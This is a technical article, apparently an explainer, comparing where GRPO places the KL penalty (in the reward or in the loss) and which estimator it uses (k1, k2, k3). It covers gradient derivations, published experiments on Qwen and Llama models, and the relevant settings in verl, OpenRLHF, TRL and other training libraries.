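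Now suppose a response has two tokens. For the first, the policy and the reference model both give A and B a probability of 0.5. After A, their probabilities for the second token also match. After B, the reference model splits its probability evenly between two options, but the policy splits it 0.9 to 0.1, a reverse KL of 0.368. At the first position the log-ratio is zero, so a token-level loss has no gradient there. But choosing B leads to a divergence that choosing A avoids, so a true reverse-KL penalty would make B less likely. Its gradient with respect to B's logit at the first position is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.368, or 0.092.

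The number of missing terms grows with the square of the response length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the full gradient has 500,500 products of a log-ratio and a ∇log π_θ, and the gradient of the token-level loss keeps 1,000 of them. Omitting the rest loses information but also removes noise.

This also limits the equivalence that Liu and colleagues prove. They treat the whole response as one action, so their k2 is half the square of the summed log-ratios, and its gradient includes the effects on later tokens. GRPO's loss instead sums a separate term for each token, so replacing k3 with k2 in that loss gives half the sum of the squared log-ratios, whose gradient is correct only at the token level.

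Token-level k3 in the loss is harder to classify. At each position, its gradient follows that of the forward KL between next-token distributions, but the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas the forward KL between whole responses would use text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the gradient of token-level k3 is not part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The penalty can still discourage the policy from narrowing its token choices at positions it reaches, but continuations it no longer reaches have no effect on the loss.

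Shah and colleagues tested the gradients on a small model of binary sequences for which they could compute the exact gradient. They ran 200 trials of 1,000 sequences for each combination of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement (reward or loss). Only k1 in the reward stayed close to the exact gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

Yao and colleagues' method, which subtracts the log-ratios of the current and all later tokens, uses this full gradient. They also tried using k3 for the later tokens. That is correct on average, but because k3 is never negative, every token is penalized for whatever follows it. Their k1 version did better, so they made it the default. They also tried to centre the k3 penalties by subtracting the average KL per token times the number of tokens remaining, which made results worse on five of six benchmarks. They attribute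 this to a coarse estimate of the baseline. Another possible reason is that the current token can affect the response's length, so this quantity is not a true baseline and may bias the gradient.

### What the experiments show

Tang and Munos began with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among 100 options and each gradient is estimated from four samples. When the only objective was to reduce the reverse KL, k2 in loss reduced it steadily and k3 in loss reduced it more slowly. The KL rose with k1 in loss, probably because gradient noise moved the weights at random. When they added rewards, k2 in loss brought the policy close to the optimum of the reverse-KL objective, and more samples brought it closer. With k3 in loss, the policy settled on the optimum of the forward-KL objective.

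Tang and Munos found much less difference in ordinary training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 MATH problems and plotted the reward against the KL needed to reach it. k3 in loss and the k2 gradient gave similar curves at different values of β, while k1 in loss needed the most KL for a given reward. They suggest that the policy stayed too close to the reference model for the direction of the KL to matter, as at p = 0.6 in the example above. They expect that long reasoning runs, where the policy moves much further, might differ, but they did not test this.

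To study a large gap between models, one experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL as the only objective. Using k3 in the loss did little to reduce the reverse KL, while the token-level k2 gradient did reduce it. The full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster, and faster still with methods that lower the gradient's noise. Measuring the reverse KL favours k2, since k3 in the loss does not target it. But the forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the models match, so an effective forward penalty should lower the reverse KL as well. Noise from rare tokens may explain why k3 made so little progress, given only four samples per gradient.

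Liu and colleagues ran GRPO on two Qwen2.5-Math models, using about 7,300 mathematics problems, eight responses per problem and on-policy updates. As the derivation predicts, k1 in loss behaved almost exactly like training with no penalty. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it ended further from the reference model than training with no penalty did, after a sudden jump late in the run. At the same β, k2 in loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 in loss did, and rewards varied less.

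Benchmark scores did not follow the quality of the gradient. The table gives the average percentage scores on mathematics and on general reasoning.

| | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
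| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The correct gradient came last among the trained models in every column. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.5, more than 12 times the value in DeepSeekMath, so the penalty was probably far too strong, and k3 probably did slightly less harm because it constrained the policy less. The general scores support this explanation. Without a penalty, training on mathematics raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.2% to 81.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model is unlikely to have learned that much science from mathematics problems. It probably learned to give its answers in the expected form, and a strong penalty prevented even that. The experiment confirms the theory about k1 in loss but provides little evidence about whether k2 or k3 is the better regulariser. Determining that would require tuning β for each or comparing them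 at the same KL.

### Whether "biased" means "worse"

With k3 in the loss, the gradient is a biased estimate of the reverse KL's gradient. For a single choice, it is an unbiased estimate of the forward KL's gradient. Tang and Munos call this a bug rather than a design, reasonably, since Shao and colleagues justified k3 as an estimate of the reverse KL. The forward KL is still a usable regulariser, even though it was not the intended one.

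One real difference lies in where training would end up. With a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β). With a forward-KL penalty, as Tang and Munos note, it is β·π_ref/(c − R), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the earlier example of a reference model that is right 20% of the time. If each response counts as a single choice and there is no division by the standard deviation, the best policies have these accuracies:

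| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 97% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99% |

As β shrinks, the error rate falls exponentially with the reverse KL but only in proportion to β with the forward KL, because the forward KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to wrong answers. Switching from reverse to forward KL at the same small β therefore lowers the maximum accuracy the policy can reach, and a β tuned for one placement may not suit the other.

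The best policies under the forward and reverse KL both multiply the reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, so both keep equally good answers in their original proportions. This gives only limited support to people who prefer the forward KL because they expect it to preserve variety, as many do. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues that similarly argues that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how rewards compare with reference probabilities. The direction of the KL could still matter before training reaches the optimum, since the forward KL pulls harder on a nearly collapsed policy.

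Direct comparisons of the two directions tend to favour the reverse KL. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each, using k3-type estimates and accounting for effects on later tokens in both cases. The reverse version solved more problems within 16 attempts on five of six benchmarks, including 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500. The forward version did better on AIME 2025, a competition for American high-school students, with 18.9% against 11.8%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the forward KL kept the policy more random than is useful for mathematics. They tested only one small model, and their forward version was not GRPO's usual token-level loss. Shah and colleagues tested that loss, and their results also favour the unbiased gradient.

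## The options in open training libraries: verl, OpenRLHF, TRL and others

Most developers set the KL penalty through options in an open-source training library rather than writing it themselves. These options determine which gradient the policy receives, but their names often don't make clear which one it is.

### One batch through verl

ByteDance's library verl can put the KL penalty in the reward, the loss, or both. Its default batch holds 1,024 prompts with one response each, according to verl's *Config Explanation* (October 2026). GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, so the developer has to raise the number of responses per prompt.

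After the policy generates its responses, verl computes the log-probability of every sampled token under the old policy. If either KL option is on, it also computes them under the reference model. A reward function then scores each response, and verl stores the score in the last entry of a row that has one entry per token and zeros everywhere else.

verl applies the option `use_kl_in_reward` at this point. Its code, reproduced in the blog post *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现* (qlhh, 2025), subtracts β times the KL estimate from each token's reward. The estimate uses the old policy's log-probabilities because the update has not started yet.

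To compute the GRPO advantage, verl's source code then sums each response's per-token rewards, subtracts the group mean, divides by the group's standard deviation plus 0.000001, and assigns the result to every token in the response. An in-reward penalty therefore goes through the same division that caused trouble in the DeepSeekMath example, and the sum removes any record of which tokens had drifted. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* gives the default β for this penalty as 0.001, which is not small enough to avoid the problem.

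Even if the log-ratios in a group of correct responses had a standard deviation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of their scores would be 0.00001 at that β. That is ten times the constant in the denominator, so the advantages would be about 91% as large as they would be without the constant. Setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to False removes the division by the standard deviation.

The option `use_kl_loss` acts last. verl splits the batch into four mini-batches of 256 prompts and updates the policy after each. At each update it recomputes the KL estimate with the current policy's log-probabilities, averages it over tokens as it does the rest of the loss, multiplies it by `kl_loss_coef` and adds it to the loss. The penalty in the loss therefore changes as the policy is updated, while the penalty in the reward stays fixed for the whole batch. From the second update on, the samples come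 from a slightly older policy. The code that qlhh reproduces does not reweight the KL term to correct for this, so the on-policy gradients derived earlier hold only approximately.

The same coefficient also has a different effect in the loss than in the reward. If β = 0.001 and a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.01, k2 or k3 in the loss multiplies each token's ∇log π_θ by about 0.00001. In the reward, the log-ratios add up to 10, so the multiplier is 0.01 for every token. GRPO then subtracts the part of this that the whole group shares and rescales the rest.

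### Turning on both

The verl documentation says that when `use_kl_loss` is on, "we are not applying KL in the reward function", but the code in qlhh's post does not enforce this. The KL penalties in the reward and the loss have separate options, and the documentation says that the reference model loads when either or both are on. A developer who turns on both therefore penalises the policy twice. With k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, the update would combine a reverse-KL penalty rescaled by GRPO with a forward-KL penalty on each token.

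In one set of experiments, Shah and colleagues put the KL penalty in both the reward and the loss, using the same estimator in each, because the two parts then add up to the correct reverse-KL gradient. They trained with RLOO, which compares each response with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, that division would rescale the reward part but not the loss part, so the sum would no longer be the correct gradient. The sum would also be wrong if the reward and loss coefficients differed, which verl allows.

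### What the estimator names do

verl's code offers k1, k2, k3 and `abs`, the absolute value of the log-ratio. (The documentation also lists `full`, but selecting it raises an error.) One function computes the estimate for both placements, and it accepts k1 in the loss, which is no penalty on average, and k3 in the reward, which can push the policy away from the reference model.

When `abs` is used in the loss, its coefficient is +1 or −1 however small the log-ratio is, so the pull toward the reference model does not weaken as the policy gets closer to it. In the earlier two-token example at p = 0.6, the `abs` gradient is 0.48, about five times the correct 0.097.

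verl also accepts a plus sign after the name of an estimator. `k3+` reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2, the substitution described in the previous section. In the loss, `k1+` therefore gives the correct token-level gradient, unlike plain `k1`. In the reward the plus sign has no effect, because no gradient passes through the estimate there, so `k3+` in the reward is still plain k3. The description of the same function in verl's *Trainer Interface* for version 0.5 does not mention the substitution, so it is probably newer than that version.

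verl limits k3 to at most 10. Above that limit the estimate is constant, so its gradient is zero. k3 reaches 10 when a token is about 13.6 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so when k3 is in the loss, tokens past this point no longer contribute a gradient toward the reference model. Such tokens supply most of k3's average gradient when the policy is far from the reference model. In the two-token example at p = 0.99, the limit cuts the gradient from 0.49 to 0.005, while the correct value is 0.045. The limit removes a lot of noise, but also nearly all of the forward-KL behaviour that the formula implies. With `k3+`, the limit affects only the reported value, not the gradient. Shah and colleagues ran their on-policy experiments in verl, so their k3 results probably include this limit.

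### OpenRLHF, TRL and others

OpenRLHF has one switch instead of two. According to its *RL Training Guide*, the penalty goes in the reward unless the developer sets `--algo.kl.use_loss`, which moves it to the loss. The guide recommends k1 for the reward and k2 or k3 for the loss, and the software prints a warning for other pairings. The warning would flag both of the mistakes that verl's function accepts.

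In OpenRLHF, selecting GRPO's advantage does not move the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. That takes a separate option, and the guide says only that the GRPO setting "typically pairs with" it and k3. A developer who selects GRPO but forgets the loss option gets a penalty in the reward at β = 0.01. How much harm this does depends on whether the software subtracts the penalty before or after group normalisation, which the guide does not specify.

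TRL, Hugging Face's training library, supports the KL penalty only in the loss for GRPO. Its documentation page, *GRPO Trainer*, lists k3 as the estimator, with no upper limit in the formula, and a default β of 0. Two options, both off by default, change the penalty. One multiplies the estimate by an importance ratio to correct its bias. The other periodically updates the reference model. With its default settings, it does this every 512 steps, using a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% previous reference.

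XTuner also puts the penalty in its GRPO loss and leaves it off by default. Trinity-RFT has separate KL functions for the reward and the loss. An example in ModelScope's *Configuration Guide* sets the one for the reward to `none` and the one for the loss to `k2`. If the developer sets neither, the choice depends on the algorithm. Shah and colleagues list `use_kl_in_reward=True` and `kl_estimator_type="k1"`, both under `trainer.algorithm`, as the SkyRL settings that put k1 in the reward.

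| Library and version | KL in reward | KL in loss | Estimators | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (code July 2026, settings October 2026) | `use_kl_in_reward` | `use_kl_loss` | k1, abs, k2, k3, and "+" variants | KL loss off; k3 at 0.001 if turned on |
| OpenRLHF (0.10.2) | Unless the loss option is on | `--algo.kl.use_loss` | k1, k2, k3 | In the reward, at 0.01 |
| TRL (main branch, mid-2026; stable release 1.6.0) | No option | `beta` | k3, with optional correction | Off |
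| XTuner (v1, undated) | No option in the GRPO loss | `use_kl_loss` | k1, abs, k2, k3 | Off; coefficient 0.001, no estimator preset |
| Trinity-RFT (undated) | `kl_penalty_fn` | `kl_loss_fn` | Include k2 and k3 | Depends on the algorithm |

A library's defaults can change when another company packages it. A Huawei Cloud guide uses verl's option names but lists the default for `use_kl_loss` as True, while verl's default is False. In verl, choosing GRPO's advantage calculation does not turn on its KL penalty. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to set `use_kl_loss` to True for GRPO and to False for Dr. GRPO, a later variant.

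RLinf's *YAML Configuration* is ambiguous about where the KL penalty is applied. It shows a GRPO setup and describes `kl_beta` as the weight of a penalty "added to rewards", with k3 as the example estimator. Read literally, this puts k3 in the reward, which gives the wrong gradient. The phrase may instead be a loose description of a loss term, and only the code can show which is correct.

### How TRL's default became zero

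TRL once used DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 as its default. In February 2025, ingambe (2025) proposed a change to the library to support training without the penalty. A maintainer asked for any reference suggesting that GRPO could give good results that way. ingambe replied with a run of the documentation's example script, which rewards completions for being close to 20 characters long. This toy task can show that the code works, but it provides little evidence about training reasoning models without the penalty.

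Hugging Face now justifies TRL's default of zero for β, the KL penalty's coefficient, by citing Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trained reasoning models without the penalty. It also notes that leaving the penalty out has become common practice, with Dr. GRPO and DAPO as examples. The default had changed by November 2025, when Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, a guide to a library that builds on TRL, listed it as 0.0. A script that doesn't set β could therefore train with a penalty in early 2025 and without one a year later. Hugging Face avoids this in its own recipes for reproducing published work by setting β explicitly. For example, the DeepSeek-R1 recipe in the *TRL documentation* sets it to 0.001.

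The zero default also has a practical reason, which is that TRL does not load the reference model at β = 0, saving memory and time. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone take about 14 GB. OpenRLHF also drops the reference model when its coefficient is zero. In verl, loading depends on the on/off options, so setting `kl_loss_coef` to 0 while `use_kl_loss` is on removes the penalty but still loads the reference model.

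That setting is useful because verl still logs the KL from the reference model. TRL logs it only when β is not zero, so removing the penalty also removes the standard measure of how far the policy has drifted. A very small β would keep the measurement, but TRL would then have to load the reference model.

The printed loss doesn't show whether the policy is learning. With one update per batch, the ratio of the current to the old policy is 1 and the advantages in a group average to zero, so under the original GRPO averaging the loss equals β times the KL. In a 2025 forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the user's KL rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. At β = 0.04 that makes a loss of about 0.00002, which looks like zero although the policy is learning. At β = 0 the printed loss would be exactly zero even though its gradient would be nonzero.

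### When two papers report "GRPO with KL"

Two papers can both report GRPO with a KL penalty at β = 0.001 even though their training runs optimised different objectives. One run might have used verl with k1 in the reward, so that the penalty passed through the group normalisation, while the other might have used TRL with k3 in the loss and no limit on its value. A run with `k3+` in verl would have had yet another gradient. To tell these runs apart, a reader would need to know the penalty's placement, the exact estimator, the normalisation and the library version, as well as the algorithm and β.

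β itself may not be constant. verl and OpenRLHF both have an adaptive controller that adjusts the coefficient towards a target KL. In verl it acts on the in-reward penalty, while the loss coefficient is fixed. A paper that reports only the initial value may therefore describe just the beginning of its run. Fixed values vary widely as well. OpenRLHF's guide uses 0.01 for its standard in-reward penalty and 0.00001 for its reasoning recipe, which puts k2 in the loss. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports 0.05 in the loss for open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code.

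Published KL curves don't all measure distance from the same policy. TRL's `kl` metric measures distance from the reference model, while verl's `ppo_kl` and the KL figures that XTuner's GRPO loss always records measure distance from the old policy. A run can have a tiny `ppo_kl` at every step and still end up far from its starting policy. Hugging Face's guide describes clipping as a limit on deviation from the "reference policy", although the ratio in its formula uses the old policy.

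Even complete settings can go out of date. Shah and colleagues list `use_kl_loss` and `kl_estimator` as the relevant OpenRLHF options, but version 0.10.2 renamed its options and no longer accepts the old style. They ran their asynchronous experiments, in which the policy trains on samples from older versions of itself, in Prime Intellect's library Prime-RL. They report that Prime-RL now "seems to have removed" its KL loss, so anyone repeating those runs would probably need to use an older version or add the term back.

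## A controlled comparison of placements by Shah and colleagues, 2025

Published runs that use a KL penalty differ in so many settings that we can learn little about placement by comparing their scores. Shah and colleagues varied only the estimator, its placement and β. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each problem and used each batch for one update, so training was on-policy.

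Shah and colleagues computed advantages with RLOO, whose baseline here is the mean reward of the other four responses. RLOO does not rescale a penalty in the reward, which makes the comparison cleaner, but the on-policy results are for an algorithm closely related to GRPO, not GRPO itself.

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Unfortunately, they did not test k2, which is the simplest way to correct the token-level gradient while keeping the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does.

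### Which configurations were stable

With k3 in the reward, training collapsed completely or partly at every β on both models. The derivation predicts problems because this penalty can push the policy away from the reference model.

k1 in the loss should have no effect on average. On Qwen it behaved like training without a penalty at β = 0.05 and 0.1, but became unstable at 0.3 and 1. On Llama it was stable only at 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise to the gradient, and RLOO makes it easy to see how much. Putting k1 in the loss is the same as subtracting β from every response's advantage. If four of the five responses are right, they have an advantage of 0.25 each and the wrong one has −1. At β = 0.3 the right answers drop to −0.05, so the update pushes down on all five responses. At β = 1 no response can ever have a positive advantage. These shifts cancel over many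 batches, but each individual update still contains them.

Noise can't fully explain these results, though, since Llama failed at 0.05 but not at 0.1, where the added noise is twice as large. Some of these outcomes were probably due to chance.

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with k1 in the loss and four updates per batch, and it collapsed at every β. They attribute this to the samples being slightly off-policy. A more specific reason is that the average of ∇log π_θ is zero only over the current policy's own samples. In the earlier two-token example, suppose the old policy gave A a probability of 0.9 and the current policy gives it 0.95. The average gradient of k1 with respect to the logit is then 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, so training raises the probability of A further. If the current policy gives A 0.85, the gradient is +0.05 and training lowers the probability further. In both cases the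 term pushes the current policy away from the old one, and the push gets stronger as the gap widens. Clipping does not stop this because it applies only to the reward term. With k1 in the reward, four updates per batch did not cause a collapse.

k3 in the loss trained stably at every β, although its gradient is not that of the reverse KL. Shah and colleagues explain this by comparing it to distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. Here the reference model is the teacher, and the policy imitates it on text that the policy wrote itself. This is a good explanation, but it weakens their broader conclusion that biased gradients make training unpredictable. In these runs, stability seems to have depended on whether the term pulled the policy towards the reference model at all.

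### How much better k1 in the reward was

Shah and colleagues took the policies from the two stable configurations after 250 training steps and tested them on MATH500, on MATH² (a harder set of 210 problems), and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 samples per question and three seeds.

| | Before training | k1 in reward, β = 0.05 | k3 in loss, β = 0.05 | k1 in reward, β = 0.1 | k3 in loss, β = 0.1 |
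|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 26.3 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen, MATH² | 12.9 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, physics | 13.3 | 50.8 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 10.3 | 43.1 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen, biology | 17.3 | 64.7 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 42.5 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.6 | 48.1 | 41.9 | 46.2 | 43.4 |
| Llama, MATH² | 9.7 | 22.6 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama, physics | 43.2 | 67.1 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 59.8 |
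| Llama, chemistry | 30.6 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama, biology | 59.2 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 76.0 |

At equal β, k1 in the reward scored higher in all 20 comparisons. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues report relative gains for Qwen of 6.21% on the two mathematics sets and 19.06% on the three science sets. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). Some of the individual gaps are tiny. On the 113-question chemistry set, k1 in the reward led by 0.4 percentage points for Llama, which is less than half a question.

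The direction of the result is convincing, but equal β does not mean equal penalty strength. On Qwen, k3 in the loss at β = 0.05 scored within two points of k1 in the reward at β = 0.1 on all five tests. On Llama, k1 at 0.1 was 4.3 points ahead on MATH500, but k3 at 0.05 was 3.6 points ahead on chemistry. So changing the placement mattered about as much as halving β. A developer who already has k3 in the loss could perhaps get most of the benefit by lowering β.

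Smaller β gave better results throughout the table, except for Llama on MATH500 with k3 in the loss. Accuracy on the MATH test set during training followed the same trend. The comparison on science questions does not include a policy trained at β = 0, so it cannot show whether k1 in the reward generalises better than no penalty. This gap is serious because better performance outside the training domain is the main benefit that Shah and colleagues claim for the correct gradient.

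Qwen's science scores are also hard to interpret. Before training, the model answered 17.3% of the biology questions correctly with its chat template, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and 39.8% without it. Much of the problem was therefore the form of its answers, and training on MATH problems doesn't teach biology. The large science gains may mostly reflect how far each penalty let the policy move away from a bad starting format. Llama could already answer in a chat format, and its science scores barely depended on the placement.

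Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation of the gap and did not find one. On MATH and MMLU biology, they measured the forward KL from the reference model and the entropy of the policy (how evenly it spreads its probability over tokens). The forward KL was lower with k3 in the loss, and the entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. The first result is expected from a penalty whose gradient is that of a forward KL, but it could also mean that k3 in the loss was the tighter constraint at the same β. Tang and Munos plotted reward against KL instead of comparing runs at a single β, and they found little difference between k3 and k2 in the loss.

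The entropy result suggests another possible cause. A policy with lower entropy samples its most probable token more often, which can raise its average accuracy at temperature 1, the setting in these evaluations. However, the paper lists a min-p of 1.0. Taken literally, that setting discards every token except the most probable one, which would rule this explanation out.

### The penalty in both places

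Shah and colleagues also tested using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. They ran this test on Qwen with β = 0.1 for 150 training steps.

| Accuracy, % | k1 in reward | k1 in both | k3 in both | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| MATH² | 37 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| Physics | 44 | 41 | 45 | 37 |
| Chemistry | 37 | 36 | 41 | 28 |
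| Biology | 52 | 55 | 59 | 44 |

k3 ruined training when used only in the reward and came last when used only in the loss, yet using it in both places gave the best results on the science questions. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the gradient matters, because the result is hard to explain unless the two errors cancel, as the derivation predicts.

The test also shows roughly how much scores can differ between equivalent methods. The first three columns have the same average gradient, but their biology scores range from 52% to 59%. Adding k1 to the loss contributes only noise, yet biology rose by three points and MATH² fell by three. With k3 in the loss, mathematics scores were one or two points behind the next-worst column, which is within that range. The eight-point deficit on chemistry and biology is larger, though the problem with Qwen's answer format applies here too.

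### Training on samples from older policies

Large training runs are often asynchronous, with some machines generating responses while others update the policy. This reduces waiting, but the responses come from older weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Both setups had a lag of 10 updates and used Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, with 16 responses per prompt and β = 0.005.

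Training was unstable on both tasks without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. In the final tests of the MATH policies, k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on all five sets. The scores were 66.4% and 63.7% on MATH500, and 43.5% and 37.2% on chemistry, where the gap was widest.

In an on-policy experiment on code, Shah and colleagues got the best results without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, where the model reads a program and predicts its output from its input, or the reverse, without running it. The training set had 15,000 generated problems, and responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long. The penalty's coefficient was β = 0.1, 20 times the one in the asynchronous runs, so a lighter penalty might have done little harm. Still, the result is consistent with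 the asynchronous runs, because with fresh samples there was no instability for the penalty to prevent, and it only held the policy back.

Old samples are risky because of the gap between the current policy and the one that generated them. A fixed reference model might help because two policies that both stay close to it can't be very far from each other. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a more direct remedy. Its GRPO baseline reuses each batch for several updates and adds a reverse-KL penalty, with β = 0.04, measured from the policy that generated the samples. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks where the only reward comes at the end and is usually zero, and its error grew during training, even though clipping was in place. The reference model may therefore be the wrong policy to measure from when reusing old samples, although neither paper compares the two penalties directly.

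Old samples also distort the penalty. In the two-token example, with an old policy at 0.9 and a current policy at 0.95, the average gradient of k3 in the loss is 0.88 instead of 0.45, because the old policy sampled B twice as often as the current one would. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each form of the KL penalty needs for its gradient to be exact on such samples. For the token-level reverse KL, the π_θ/π_old weight described earlier is enough. Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty in the reward gets such a weight automatically, because PPO's ratio multiplies the whole advantage, while implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually omit it.

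That may be part of why k1 in the reward did better in the asynchronous runs. It can't explain the gap in the on-policy runs, where the ratio is always 1. Shah and colleagues did not test a corrected loss term, and they note that none of their four configurations gives the exact sequence-level gradient when the samples are old.

### Where other comparisons agree and disagree

In Liu and colleagues' experiments at β = 0.5, k3 in the loss scored slightly higher on average than k2 in the loss on both models. If the correct gradient raised scores, k2 should also have beaten k3 here. On the 7-billion-parameter model, k3 also earned more reward during parts of early and middle training, although its responses were shorter and less consistent in length.

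The two studies disagree about whether the correct gradient performs better, but in both, the looser penalty scored higher, which may explain the results. Liu and colleagues found that k3 in the loss constrained the policy less than k2 in the loss. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward let the forward KL grow larger than k3 in the loss did. The disagreement may also arise because k2 in a token-level loss ignores effects on later tokens, while k1 in the reward includes them. An experiment with all three configurations, each at its own best β, could separate these explanations.

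k2 has a much clearer advantage in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in the tokens in any order. They have no left-to-right token probabilities, so Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treat the whole response as one action and replace its log-probability with an estimated lower bound. They compared the three estimators in the loss on Sudoku puzzles. With k2 the reward rose steadily and ended highest. With k1 it rose at first, then swung violently and fell to zero, while the KL estimate became strongly negative. With k3 the reward stayed low throughout, and the gradient had rare but enormous spikes.

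The collapse with k1 agrees with Shah and colleagues' results, especially as Ou and colleagues make eight updates per batch. The failure of k3 has a cause that ordinary GRPO mostly avoids. Suppose a response has 256 tokens and each is 4% less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Applied to the whole response, k3 multiplies the differences together and gives a gradient coefficient of about −30,000, compared with about −10 for k2. Applied token by token, as in GRPO, both give about −0.04 per token. This experiment is therefore good evidence against k3 on whole responses, but says little about k3 in GRPO's usual loss. (The paper's appendix also prints a formula for k3 with the ratio inverted and a sign changed. This is probably a misprint, since the main text has the correct one.)

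Liu and colleagues give a numerical example of how such spikes arise. They used k3 to estimate the KL between a narrow normal distribution and a wide one, where k3's variance is infinite. The true value was 1.13. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, k3's average ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and its standard deviation from 1.5 to 27. Most samples gave values that were too low, and the rare samples that should have made up the difference were either missing or gave huge values. In all four trials, k1's average stayed within 0.01 of the true value.

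Shah and colleagues recommend correct gradients, such as k1 in the reward, as the default for training language models. This advice is risky for GRPO in its original form, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Shah and colleagues' runs never did this, and all three of Yao and colleagues' GRPO runs with the penalty in the reward collapsed. Yao and colleagues' method, which keeps the penalty out of the division, is the closest to a replication under GRPO, and its results were mixed compared with KL in the loss.

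The advice is also untested on long responses. With k1 in the reward, the penalty sums the log-ratios of all tokens, so its noise grows with length. If the log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 1,024 tokens has a standard deviation of 3.2. At β = 0.05, this moves the reward by about 0.16, small next to the difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer. Over 32,768 tokens, a length that reasoning models can reach, the same β would move the reward by about 0.9.

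## DeepSeek-R1 and prolonged training: replacing the reference model

A fixed reference model suits a short run better than a long one. Over thousands of updates, the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards a model that the policy may have surpassed long ago. DeepSeek kept the penalty in the loss when it trained R1-Zero and R1, the reasoning models that made GRPO widely known, but it regularly replaced the reference model with the current policy.

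### DeepSeek-R1's settings

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters and no fine-tuning on worked solutions. Its rewards came from rules that checked answers and format. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) gives a β of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in DeepSeekMath. Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and a response could run to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 late in training. The run lasted 10,400 updates. Every 400 updates the current policy became the new reference model, so the run went through 26 reference models. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

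R1 itself began with fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational solutions. Its first stage of reinforcement learning used the same β and the same resets, with a clip ratio of 10. Clipping usually limits the ratio π_θ/π_old to within about 0.2 of 1, but this setting allowed a range from −9 to 11. The lower limit never applied because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, and a token with a positive advantage kept contributing to the gradient until it was 11 times as likely as under the old policy. DeepSeek's researchers report that a lower clip ratio cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. The policy took 16 updates on each batch of 8,192 responses, so the ratios could move away from 1, but clipping could have stopped only extreme changes.

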